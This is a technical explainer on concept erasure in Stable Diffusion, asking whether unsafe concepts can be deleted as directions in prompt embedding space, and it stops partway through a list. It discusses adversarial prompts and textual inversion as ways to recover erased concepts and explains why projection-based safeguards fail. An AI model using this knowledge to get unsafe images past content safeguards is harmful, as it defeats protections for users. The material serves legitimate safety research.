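# Can unwanted concepts be isolated as directions in prompt embedding space?

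## How a prompt steers an image model, and what it would mean to isolate a concept

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Researchers have studied Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, most closely because anyone can download and alter it. These models learn from huge collections of captioned images from the web, so they also learn to reproduce things their developers don't want, such as nudity, violence or a particular painter's style. Concept erasure is any edit to a model or its inputs meant to stop the model from producing a chosen concept, where a concept is anything recognisable that an image can show.

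Before an image model draws anything, it converts the prompt into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Many erasure methods assume that a concept lies along a single direction in the space of those vectors, or within a small set of directions. If that were true of dogs, an engineer could delete them with one matrix multiplication. Retraining the model without dogs would take far more computation. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 150,000 hours of GPU time for training the first version. The deletion would also be exact, because it would remove only the part of each vector that lies along the chosen directions, and anyone could check it by measuring what remains there. Whether concepts are arranged this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which vectors are examined and what counts as removal.

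### From prompt to picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a tokenizer splits a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed dictionary. It adds a start marker before the text and an end marker after it, then repeats the end marker until the sequence is 77 positions long, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *STEDiff*. The dog prompt fills one position with the start marker, five with words, one with the end marker and seventy with repeated end markers as padding. A lookup table then supplies a vector for each token, called the token embedding, which for "dog" is the same in every prompt.

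The text encoder turns the 77 token embeddings into 77 new vectors of 768 numbers each, which together form the prompt embedding. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *Generative Models* (2026) puts CLIP's training set at about 400 million image-text pairs. Stable Diffusion's developers kept the pretrained encoder fixed while they trained the rest of the model.

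Information in this encoder flows only from earlier positions to later ones. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the encoder's causal mask. The vector at "photo" therefore contains no information about the dog, while the vectors at "dog", the end marker and the padding all do. The padding vectors contain it because CLIP has no second mask to stop them from drawing on the words. In this prompt, the word "dog" can affect 72 of the 77 vectors.

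The end marker and padding that follow a prompt's words can strongly affect the image. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) tested 458 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image. When they replaced the word vectors with zeros and left the end marker and padding alone, the pictures stayed close to the originals, scoring 0.42 on a similarity measure where they treat a value near 0.5 as a minimal visual difference. When they kept the words and zeroed everything after them, the score fell to 0.04 and the pictures collapsed. Yu and colleagues had ranked the words as more important than the padding, because masking word vectors changed their images a good deal and masking the same number of padding vectors hardly did. The disagreement is probably due partly to method, since masking a handful of padding positions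 leaves dozens of near-copies in place, whereas Kim and No masked them all. Memorised prompts are also an unusual sample, but Zhang and colleagues found that for "a man riding a bicycle" a single end-marker vector was enough to produce a similar image, which supports the view that a prompt's meaning accumulates at its end.

This is partly specific to the older model. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and the newer FLUX make little or no use of padding. In version 1.4, though, editing only the embedding at the offending word's position leaves most copies of the concept in place.

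The image generator starts from random noise. It works on a compressed version of the picture, so that a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. At each step a network predicts the noise in the grid, and the sampler takes some of that noise away. The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers of this network, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define as

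Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q holds the queries, one row for each location in the half-finished image. K and V hold the keys and values, with one row each for every position in the prompt embedding. The network computes both by multiplying the prompt embedding by learned matrices. The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of image location and prompt position. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns the 77 scores at each location into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives each location a weighted average of the values. In a toy prompt with two positions, "dog" and "photo", a location with scaled scores of 2 and 0 would receive 0.88 times the dog value plus 0.12 times the photo value.

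The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the attention output as a linear combination of the text values. Keys and values are linear functions of the prompt embedding, so a direction deleted from the embedding contributes nothing to either of them in any layer. But the attention weights are computed with a softmax, which is not linear. Changing one key shifts attention across all 77 positions, so even a precise edit to the vectors can change the picture in unintended ways.

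One more operation strengthens the influence of the prompt. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once with an empty prompt (ε_u), and the sampler combines the two predictions:

ε = ε_u + s(ε_c − ε_u)

The amplified difference is called guidance, and s is the guidance scale. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method and wrote it as (1 + w)ε_c − wε_u, which is equivalent when s = 1 + w. The sample code from CompVis sets s to 7.5, which multiplies whatever the prompt adds to the prediction by 7.5, including any trace of a concept that an edit failed to remove. After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into the finished image.

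### Deleting a direction

A direction is one line through the vector space, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. Projection, as erasure methods use it, removes from a vector its component along a direction or subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are the directions to delete, none of them a combination of the others, then what remains of a vector x is

x − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx

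The formula works from right to left. Uᵀx measures how far x extends along each column of U, and (UᵀU)⁻¹ corrects for columns that overlap or do not have length one. Multiplying by U then rebuilds the unwanted component, which is subtracted from x. For a single direction u of length one, the correction is unnecessary and the formula becomes x − u(uᵀx). *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) uses this form to explain erasure inside cross-attention.

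For a two-dimensional example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let x = (1, 1). The overlap of x with u is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the part of x along u is 1.4 times u, or (0.84, 1.12). Subtracting this from x leaves (0.16, −0.12). The overlap of this remainder with u is 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 0, so nothing along u is left and a second projection would change nothing. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the calculation is the same, but each vector has 768 numbers instead of two and the calculation is repeated for each token position.

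Suppose a harmless concept has the vector (1, 0). Its overlap with u is 0.6, so the same projection removes (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The harmless vector has lost a fifth of its length and changed direction. It now points the same way as what is left of x and differs from it only in length. Two dimensions exaggerate the damage, since deleting one direction leaves a single line for everything else, but the mechanism is the same in any number of dimensions. The projection is guaranteed to remove the component along u, but we can't tell from the arithmetic whether u held all of the unwanted concept and nothing else, because that depends on the model.

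### Reading, steering and isolation

The idea that neural networks store concepts as directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family", and discussions of erasure often run three members of the family together:

1. Reading: a linear probe, meaning a linear classifier trained on the model's vectors, can tell whether the concept is present.
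2. Steering: moving the vectors along a direction adds the concept to the output or weakens it.
3. Isolation: deleting a subspace removes the concept and nothing else.

Erasing a concept requires the last of these, isolation. A method can read or steer a concept without isolating it, so evidence about text encoders and image generators must count only toward the claim it tests.

Reading a concept is the easiest to show and the easiest to over-interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. So a poor probe result may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong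 description of the concept. A good result shows that the information is there, but not whether the rest of the network uses it or whether it is also available along other directions that a deletion would miss.

Steering is stronger evidence because it tests how changing the vectors affects the output. The best-known example in the survey by Lee and colleagues comes from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, where raising the activity of one internal feature turned the model's text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. In a comparable experiment with images, Yu and colleagues took the prompt "My fluffy bunny doll" and multiplied the vector at "fluffy" by a chosen factor, which moves it along its own line. The doll became more or less fluffy. This kind of control can work even if the edit is quite imprecise, since a doll can still become fluffier if the lighting also changes slightly. *Understanding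 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists progressively stronger properties that "represented by a direction" might mean, and notes that meeting some of them is often enough for steering.

Isolation is a stricter requirement, since it can fail in two ways. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, call the two requirements coverage, which is how much of the unwanted meaning a removal reaches, and selectivity, which is how well it spares harmless meaning. They measure coverage as the share of a vector's squared length that lies inside the deleted subspace. A perfect removal would have a share of 100 per cent for the unwanted vector and zero for the harmless one. In the worked example, the shares are 98 per cent (1.96 out of 2) and 36 per cent.

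Removing an unwanted concept can leave every harmless concept untouched only if they are all perpendicular to it, which is doubtful. As *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates, three independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular to one another in a plane, so changing one disturbs the others. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and people can name far more things than that. It also has room for vast numbers of almost perpendicular directions, and if the overlaps were tiny, nobody would notice the damage in a picture. But related concepts are the most likely to overlap. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier that recognised most unsafe terms absent from its training data, yet projecting out a subspace built from unsafe terms failed to isolate them, because it also disturbed harmless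 neighbours such as medical emergencies and combat sports.

### How researchers measure a removal

The usual test of whether a concept has been erased is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the concept still appears in the image, as normally judged by an image classifier. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) confusingly calls the same measure for ordinary prompts the "erasure success rate", although it falls as erasure improves. How reassuring a low rate is depends on which prompts were tried. The demanding tests use adversarial prompts, which are words or optimised vectors chosen to make a model produce an erased concept.

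The other measures mostly concern what the edit has spared. The CLIP score is the similarity that CLIP assigns to an image and a piece of text. It should stay high for harmless prompts. A lower score for the erased concept means better removal, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) uses the score this way. The score is not an entirely independent measure, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 also takes its text encoder from CLIP. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of two sets of images after an image-recognition network has turned the images into vectors. Zero means identical statistics, and there is no upper limit. Because FID describes a whole set, it can miss damage to one concept closely related to the erased one. Kim and Qi give the example of removing Van Gogh and unintentionally altering other painters, and they call for tests of individual concepts.

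Textual inversion began as a way to personalise image models. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *An Image is Worth One Word* to make a model draw a particular object, such as someone's own cat, from three to five photographs. They froze the model, invented a placeholder word, and adjusted that word's token embedding until prompts containing it led the model to reconstruct the photographs. One learned vector was often enough, and the new word worked in ordinary sentences, so prompts could place the object on a beach or in an oil painting. Their experiments used an earlier latent diffusion model with a different text encoder, but the method also works with Stable Diffusion.

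Textual inversion is useful for erasure research because the learned vector need not match any existing word. Saha and colleagues use it to look for ways to recover an erased concept that a search through the vocabulary would miss. If a new token embedding makes a model draw churches after someone has erased them, the edit blocked the usual prompts for a church but did not remove the model's ability to draw one.

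## Evidence that text encoders store concepts as directions

If the vectors for "red car" and "blue car" differ in exactly the same way as those for "red house" and "blue house", then colour has its own directions, whatever the object. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. Most of their tests concern the single vector that CLIP computes from the end marker and compares with an image, not the full sequence of 77 vectors.

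### Phrases as sums

They approximate the vector of a phrase with colour c and object o as a sum:

u(c, o) ≈ u₀ + u_c + u_o

Here u₀ is the mean encoding of all combinations of colour and object. The colour vector u_c is the mean encoding of all phrases containing that colour, minus u₀, and the object vector u_o is calculated the same way. Trager and colleagues call u_c and u_o "ideal words", because they combine like words but do not match the encoding of any real word. No other choice of colour and object vectors gives a smaller total squared error.

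Suppose a text encoder produces (5, 1) for "red car", (1, 1) for "blue car", (5, 3) for "red house" and (1, 5) for "blue house". The mean of these vectors is (3, 2.5). The two red phrases average (5, 2), and subtracting the mean gives (2, −0.5) as the ideal word for red. The two car phrases average (3, 1), so the ideal word for car is (0, −1.5). Adding the mean and both ideal words gives (5, 0.5) for "red car", which differs from the true vector by 0.5. The error arises because changing red to blue shifts the car vector by (−4, 0) but the house vector by (−4, 2).

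Arbitrary vectors would not fit this formula. Five colours and four objects make 20 phrases, whose vectors could span 20 dimensions, but an additive set spans at most 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. One reason to expect additivity in CLIP is that its training treats the inner product of a text vector and an image vector as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant, so adding text vectors multiplies probabilities. Trager and colleagues proved that the sum is exact if and only if colour and object are statistically independent given any image, meaning that once the image is known, learning which colour the caption mentions doesn't change the probability of each object. Captions won't satisfy this perfectly, but the additive vectors still select the same caption as the original vectors if the best colour for an image doesn't depend on which object the caption names, and the best object doesn't depend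 on the colour.

The fit was good but not exact. On MIT-States, a dataset that combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, the average error was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between pairs of the original vectors. Averaging the encodings of the real adjective and the real noun gave a larger error, 0.43. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, the average error was 0.16, compared with 0.58 between pairs of the original vectors and 0.51 for averaging the encodings.

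Some of this additivity comes from shared words rather than shared meaning. Even an encoder with random weights gave roughly additive vectors for phrases such as "red car" and "red house". Its error on MIT-States was only 0.04, although its vectors were also much closer together, at 0.10. Words with no text in common provide better evidence. In the trained encoder, "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" formed a regular pattern, as did countries and their capitals, but neither pattern appeared in the random encoder.

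To label an MIT-States image, CLIP would normally compare it with all 28,175 adjective-noun pairs. Comparing it with 360 ideal words instead raised accuracy for pairs from 7.7 to 11.5 per cent. On the shoe images, accuracy for pairs fell slightly, from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent.

Another experiment comes closer to erasure because it aimed to make CLIP ignore an attribute. CLIP tends to confuse landbirds with waterbirds when the background is misleading, and its accuracy on the worst-affected group of images was 45.3 per cent. Averaging the prompt vectors over many backgrounds raised this to 64.6 per cent, and an existing method that projects out the subspace spanned by the background prompts raised it to 61.4. When the task was to recognise hair colour regardless of gender, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8 to 83.9 per cent, but projection lowered it to 71.1. A calibrated projection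 did better than the plain one on both tasks, reaching 68.8 per cent on birds and 76.1 on hair colour. An encoder can therefore have enough linear structure for averaging to work well even when plain projection doesn't help.

Projecting out one factor's direction leaves the other factors intact only if their directions are perpendicular to it, and additivity does not guarantee this. In the toy example, the ideal words for red and car are not perpendicular, so deleting the red direction would also remove a component of car's ideal word about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

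The meaning of an ideal word also depends on which phrases are averaged to compute it. Given the prompt "a photo of a green house", Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws a greenhouse. When Trager and colleagues computed an ideal word for green from several objects, this time applying the method to the whole sequence of vectors, the model drew a house painted green. When they computed it from houses alone, strengthening the ideal word made the building look more like a greenhouse. Idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" fitted the additive formula less well than ordinary phrases. Adding a simple setting such as a beach worked in the generated images, but "underwater" and "in a volcano" did not. The examples used to build a direction for an unwanted concept likewise determine which sense of the concept it captures.

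### Concepts in the noise prediction

A second line of evidence, often cited alongside the first, concerns different vectors. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui et al., 2023) defines a concept as a subspace of the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image given a prompt. The score points towards the small change to a noisy image that would best improve its match with the prompt. It equals the noise prediction ε_c from the guidance formula, up to a factor that depends on the step. In Stable Diffusion, the score is a vector of 16,384 numbers, one for each entry in the 64-by-64-by-4 grid, and it changes with the noisy image.

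Their theory treats a prompt as a probability distribution over concepts. For example, "a person" leaves the subject's sex open, while "a woman" fixes it. Two concepts have separate subspaces if the image is "causally separable", meaning that one part of its content depends only on the first concept, another only on the second, and an invertible function combines these parts with whatever is unrelated to either concept. The probability of the image is then a product of one factor per concept and a remainder. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score, which is the gradient of the log probability, splits into one term per concept plus a term that neither concept affects.

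The condition can fail for ordinary concepts. A male deer has antlers and a man does not, so no part of an image shows sex independently of species. Wang and colleagues estimated a direction for sex from a buck and a doe, but the edit failed when they applied that direction to a portrait of a nurse.

To change a portrait's style, the method works as follows:

1. Write prompts that vary the style and nothing else, such as "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style". The authors used 28 styles.
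2. At the current noisy image, predict the noise for each prompt, and subtract the prediction for one reference prompt from all the others.
3. Find the main directions among these differences. They form the estimated style subspace, and P is the matrix that projects onto it.
4. Replace the original score with s_edit = (I − P)s_orig + P s_new, where I is the identity matrix and s_new is the score for a prompt in the desired style.

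If causal separability holds, a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 directions, so one direction is enough to distinguish dog from cat. Style could need many more, unless it breaks down into a few simpler attributes such as colour and brushstroke.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion by combining seven subjects with seven styles that rarely go together, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting, and asking ten people to compare the results. The raters preferred Concept Algebra in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, an ordinary prompt in 16.2 per cent, and adding the style's score without confining it to a subspace in 16.4 per cent. They rejected all three in the remaining 19.8 per cent. The gap between Concept Algebra and simple addition suggests that restricting the edit to the subspace protected the subject.

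This is good evidence that some concepts have their own subspaces in the generator's output. It is only indirect evidence about the prompt embedding, because the network between them is nonlinear, and one fixed direction in the embedding may correspond to a different direction in the score at every step. Concept Algebra also replaces one style with another, whereas erasure by projection would set the component in the style subspace to zero. The theory gives no reason to think that zero means "no style".

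### Steering with difference vectors

Editing the prompt embedding itself provides a more direct test. The simplest method is to encode "an old person" and "a young person", then subtract the vector for "person" in the second prompt from the vector for "person" in the first. Averaging the differences from many similar pairs gives a more stable direction. In Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to version 1.4, adding more or less of this difference to the vector for "person" gradually changes how old the person looks. The edit can target one of two people in a prompt, and directions for several attributes can be added together.

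However, a direction can change more than the intended concept. For example, a difference vector for the price of a car can also turn the car to face the other way. Training the direction by backpropagating errors through the image generator reduces such side effects. Subtracting a direction at the noun works only for descriptions that come before it, because the causal mask prevents later words from affecting the noun's embedding.

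In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yu and colleagues encoded "a photo of dog", replaced only the vector at "dog" with the vector at "cat" from the matching prompt, and got a cat in much the same scene. Mixing the two vectors gave a gradual transition. These are selected pictures without success rates, so they show that the control is possible but not how often it works.

Byun, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DOS*, tried to stop image models from leaving out or blending objects when a prompt names several, as in "a carrot and an ice cream cone". For the word vectors, they encoded each noun in a separate short prompt and subtracted one noun's vector from the other's. For the end marker, they encoded one prompt in which the objects were "separated" and another in which they were "mixed", and took the difference. They did the same for the pooled vector, a summary of the whole prompt that CLIP computes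 from the end marker and Stable Diffusion XL takes as an extra input. They then added the differences to the original embedding, with more weight for pairs of objects that the model was likely to confuse.

The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion XL images in which the language model GPT-4o-mini judged every object to be present and intact. Each percentage is based on 200 images.

| Vectors edited | Similar shapes | Similar textures | Different usual backgrounds | Three or four animals |
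|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 23.0 |
| Object words | 58.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 | 30.0 |
| End marker and pooled vector | 57.0 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 36.5 |
| All of them | 64.0 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 48.0 |

Editing either set of vectors helped, and editing both helped more, so the generator must use information from both. With three or four animals, the end-marker and pooled edits cut the share of images with blended objects from 27.5 to 16.0 per cent, while the share with the word edits was 29.5 per cent. Position may not fully explain this gap, because Byun and colleagues built the two kinds of difference from different prompts. They also did not test the end marker without the pooled vector. The full method also raised the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5's result on objects with similar shapes from 75.5 to 81.0 per cent.

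Together these experiments are strong evidence that directions in CLIP's output can steer images in predictable ways. Safety methods that learn a direction for unwanted content rely on this. None of the experiments tested whether a direction isolates a concept, because they checked only for a visible change in the image, not whether the old concept could still be recovered.

### Where in the prompt embedding a concept sits

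Even with a good direction for dogs, an engineer must decide which of the prompt's 77 vectors to edit, because in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the vectors for the end marker and padding also encode the dog. Kim and No attribute this to CLIP's training, which compares only the end-marker vector with images, so the encoder learns to encode the meaning of the whole prompt in that vector. The padding consists of repeated end markers, whose vectors are nearly identical to the first one's.

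Yu and colleagues blanked parts of the embedding for "a photo of dog". Stable Diffusion 1.4 still drew a dog when they blanked every word position. The dog disappeared only when they also blanked the first few padding positions. Blanking only positions 40 to 76 did not remove it, so the later padding seems to matter less.

Kim and No's experiments with memorised prompts also tested the end marker and the padding separately, and showed that the vector of each can replace the other. On their similarity scale, even 0.5 means little visible difference. Setting the end-marker vector to zero hardly changed the picture (0.95), because the padding contains the same information. Setting all the padding to zero changed it completely (0.07). But the picture stayed largely the same when they overwrote both the words and the padding with the end-marker vector (0.49), or both the words and the end marker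 with the average padding vector (0.50).

The collapse at 0.07 probably exaggerates how much the padding matters. A zeroed position has a key of zero, which still receives some weight in the softmax, and a value of zero, which contributes nothing, so seventy such positions dilute what the others pass on. On 1,500 non-memorised prompts, zeroing 70 per cent of the padding lowered the CLIP score only from 0.35 to 0.34. This result is more worrying for erasure, because an edit can destroy most of the copies and the image will still match the prompt.

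*Padding Tone*, which found the padding almost unused in Stable Diffusion 2, used a gentler test. It substituted vectors from a prompt made up entirely of padding, rather than zeros. These vectors resemble the generator's usual input but contain nothing from the original prompt. The later model also pads differently. According to Kim and No, version 2.1 uses a neutral token in place of repeated end markers. When they made a similar change in version 1.4 by padding with exclamation marks, similarity to the memorised pictures fell to 0.14, which supports their explanation.

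Even in models where the padding has no effect, information about a concept spreads beyond the vector for its own word. When *Padding Tone* kept only the end-marker vector, the CLIP score was 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the full prompt. Padding matters more in models whose developers trained the text encoder for image generation. In one of these, which uses the language model LLaMA as its encoder, the first fifth of the padding alone gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second fifth 0.23 and the third 0.17.

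Changing one word's vector can be enough to steer a picture but not to erase something from it, because the end marker and padding also carry the prompt's content. When Yu and colleagues replaced "dog" with "cat", the end marker and padding still came from the dog prompt, but the new vector was strong enough to override them. When they blanked a single word without replacing it, the overall content stayed the same. An edit meant to delete the dog must therefore also change the end marker and padding. A direction computed at the word "dog" may not work there, because information about the dog is mixed with the rest of the sentence.

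## Whether nudity, violence and artistic style occupy separate subspaces

Dogs and colours are easy to isolate as directions because a few words name them. Safety methods usually target broader concepts such as violence, which includes riots, shootings and fist fights, and people can describe each in many ways. Some safeguards still build one subspace from a list of unsafe words and remove it from every prompt's embedding. This can only work well if unsafe meanings lie close together in the text encoder's space and most harmless meanings lie elsewhere.

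Park and colleagues tested both conditions in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used seven categories that are standard in image safety research: violence, sexual content, self-harm, hate, harassment, illegal activity and shocking images. They used a language model to generate 30 words or short phrases for each category, as well as lists of similar size on harmless topics such as food, animals and household objects. After encoding each term separately, they kept only the pooled vector that summarises it. They then found the few perpendicular directions that best account for each list and treated these as the category's subspace.

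### How much the categories have in common

Principal angles measure how close two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. Averaging the squared cosines of the angles gives an overlap score from 0 to 1, which for the floor and wall is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/768, or about 0.01 if k is 8.

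For subspaces of 4 to 12 dimensions, the average overlap between two unsafe categories was 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. So nudity and violence occupy almost separate subspaces, but the same is true of almost any two lists of words. The seven categories look much more like unrelated topics than like varieties of one thing.

This test could have missed a difference from harmless language that all seven categories share, because Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average vector before comparing categories. This subtraction removes whatever a category's terms have in common. It probably also explains why even the dog breeds scored only 0.076, since subtracting their average removes most of what marks them as dogs.

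A category's subspace also depends on the words used to define it. Park and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of terms from the same category and compared the resulting subspaces. With five terms in each set, the average overlap was 0.34 for unsafe categories and 0.37 for harmless ones. With ten terms it was 0.56 and 0.62, and with twenty it was 0.65 and 0.73. The figures for twenty terms are puzzling, because a list of 30 terms can't supply two separate sets of 20. Two engineers who each chose ten words for violence would therefore delete noticeably different subspaces. The subspaces for harmless categories also varied with the choice of words, though slightly less.

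### How well a pooled subspace covers unsafe meaning

A safeguard built from known kinds of unsafe content should also work on kinds its designers left out. To test this, Park and colleagues set one category aside, built a subspace from the other six, and measured coverage (the share of squared length inside the subspace). They then divided the missing category's coverage by that of the other six. A ratio near 1 would mean the subspace had captured something common to all unsafe content. The missing category's coverage stayed far lower than that of the other six, and adding more directions did not close the gap.

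Some of this gap is unavoidable. The subspace was fitted to terms from the six categories, so its coverage of those terms will be high even if they have nothing in common. With enough directions, coverage reaches 100 per cent. A fairer comparison would use new terms from the six categories.

Park and colleagues also estimated how many directions the unsafe terms spread over, using a quantity called the effective rank. If p_j is the share of the terms' variation that lies along the j-th main direction, then

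effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

If two directions each have half the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90 per cent and the other has 10 per cent, the effective rank is 1.38.

Each unsafe category had an effective rank of about 22, and all 210 terms together had an effective rank of 187, so the terms are evidently not minor variations on a few themes. Neither figure establishes how many directions an engineer should delete. Both are limited by the length of the lists, because 30 terms can vary along at most 29 directions and 210 terms along at most 209. Longer lists could have produced higher ranks. The two figures also don't quite agree. Seven categories with 22 directions each, plus at most six directions for the differences between their averages, should give a combined rank of no more than about 160. Park and colleagues may have calculated the two figures in different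 ways.

### Why unsafe terms are easier to detect than to delete

A linear probe was much more successful. Park and colleagues trained one to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones, and it flagged 94.5 per cent of unsafe terms that it had not seen in training, but only 3.4 per cent of general harmless terms. It also flagged 27 per cent of harmless terms from neighbouring topics: combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. These lists contain "boxing", "war memorial" and "first aid class", but also "carcass" and "bleeding", which some image services might reasonably restrict. The 27 per cent figure therefore depends partly on which pictures count as shocking.

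The probe could succeed where the subspace failed because detecting a concept requires a much smaller shared component than deleting it. If every violent term had length one and a component of 0.3 along some shared direction, and harmless terms had no component along it, a probe that checked whether this component exceeded 0.15 would never make a mistake. But deleting the shared direction would remove only 0.3² = 0.09, or 9 per cent, of a violent term's squared length. The other 91 per cent would lie along directions for fists, crowds or blood, which are also present in prompts about boxing matches and operating theatres. Deleting those directions as well would increase coverage but damage harmless prompts.

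To measure that damage, Park and colleagues deleted pooled unsafe subspaces and checked how far each term moved and how many of its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's vocabulary it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, followed by harmless terms from related topics, then general harmless terms. Deleting more directions did more damage to the related terms and began to damage the general ones too. The pattern was similar in T5, a text encoder that many newer image models use, and in the larger CLIP-type encoder of Stable Diffusion XL.

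This is good evidence of a trade-off between coverage and selectivity, but squared length is an imperfect guide to what an image will show. If the 9 per cent in the example is what makes the generator draw a brutal fight instead of a boxing match, deleting it might be enough, but finding out requires generating images. When Park and colleagues deleted a pooled subspace in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rate was still 46 per cent, which suggests that low coverage matters in practice. However, they used only 30 prompts in each of three trials, and attackers had optimised many of these prompts to get round safeguards.

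The analysis has other limits. A language model wrote the word lists, and Park and colleagues encoded the terms without a sentence around them, though they report that alternative lists gave similar results. They also analysed only pooled vectors, but the image generator in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads all 77 positions. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that the end marker in this encoder consistently draws on every word in the prompt, so the pooled vector should be a fair summary. The vectors at individual words could still be either more or less compact than the pooled ones. All the measurements come from one team, which also proposes a safeguard that corrects each prompt separately, so an independent replication would be valuable.

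### Whether the categories are separate in the generator

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined how categories of harm interact in the generator's noise prediction in *When Safety Collides*. They used Safe Latent Diffusion, an existing safeguard that predicts the noise for a list of harmful keywords at every step and steers the image away from that prediction. The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images that at least one of two classifiers flagged as harmful.

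| Keywords to steer away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

For sexual prompts, only the matching keywords made much difference, and steering away from hate slightly increased the harmful rate. Violence was less separate, since steering away from illegal activity cut the harmful rate for violent prompts by about two thirds, and even the keywords for sexual content halved it. The keywords for violence, however, did little to reduce nudity. Overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, so it could not predict this difference.

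Using all seven categories was far less effective against nudity than using only the matching one. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions that partly cancel each other out, and they found some pairs that pointed in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that each category may have less influence on the result because the safeguard joins all the keywords into one text before encoding it. Xiang and colleagues also found that the relationships between categories changed from one denoising step to the next, so a single fixed arrangement of subspaces would not describe them well.

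Saha and colleagues present evidence that a concept may be more compact in its effect on the image than in the text encoder. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with phrases such as "a photo of" followed by one word, and recorded how each layer's output differed from its output for an empty prompt. For each channel, they kept the average strength of the change but not its position in the image. They then averaged over three random seeds and 50 denoising steps, which gave each word a vector of 176,964 numbers describing its effect on the generator.

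In a heat map of these vectors, ten words related to nudity had high and low values in similar places, while ten random words had more varied patterns. The similarity is plausible because words that differ in tone, grammar and associations can still produce similar pictures. Many of the differences that make unsafe terms look scattered in the text encoder may not affect the generator's output.

But the comparison is weak. Saha and colleagues give no similarity score for the two groups, and random words were bound to look more varied because they have little in common. Ten dog breeds might look as alike as the ten nudity-related words did. A more useful test would check whether harmless words about swimming or medicine steer the generator differently from nudity-related words, but the heat map doesn't include any. Words that steer the generator similarly also don't necessarily have the same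 meaning. In one example, a search for words that steer like "apple" can return "fruit", so Saha and colleagues check the pictures for each word before adding it to the list of things to erase.

Erasure results offer some indirect support. Saha and colleagues compared their method of choosing related words with choices made by several general vision-language models. Their method led to lower attack success rates for nudity, an artist's style and an object, and larger vision-language models did not match it. So the steering vectors probably contain useful information about which words evoke a concept. But Saha and colleagues caution that success with linear projection does not imply that concepts are linear throughout the model.

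### Narrow and broad concepts

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that a single direction can represent a narrow concept, such as a cartoon character, but not a broad one such as violence. They started from pictures instead of word lists:

1. Write pairs of prompts that are the same except that one contains the concept.
2. Generate images for both prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and encode them with CLIP's image encoder.
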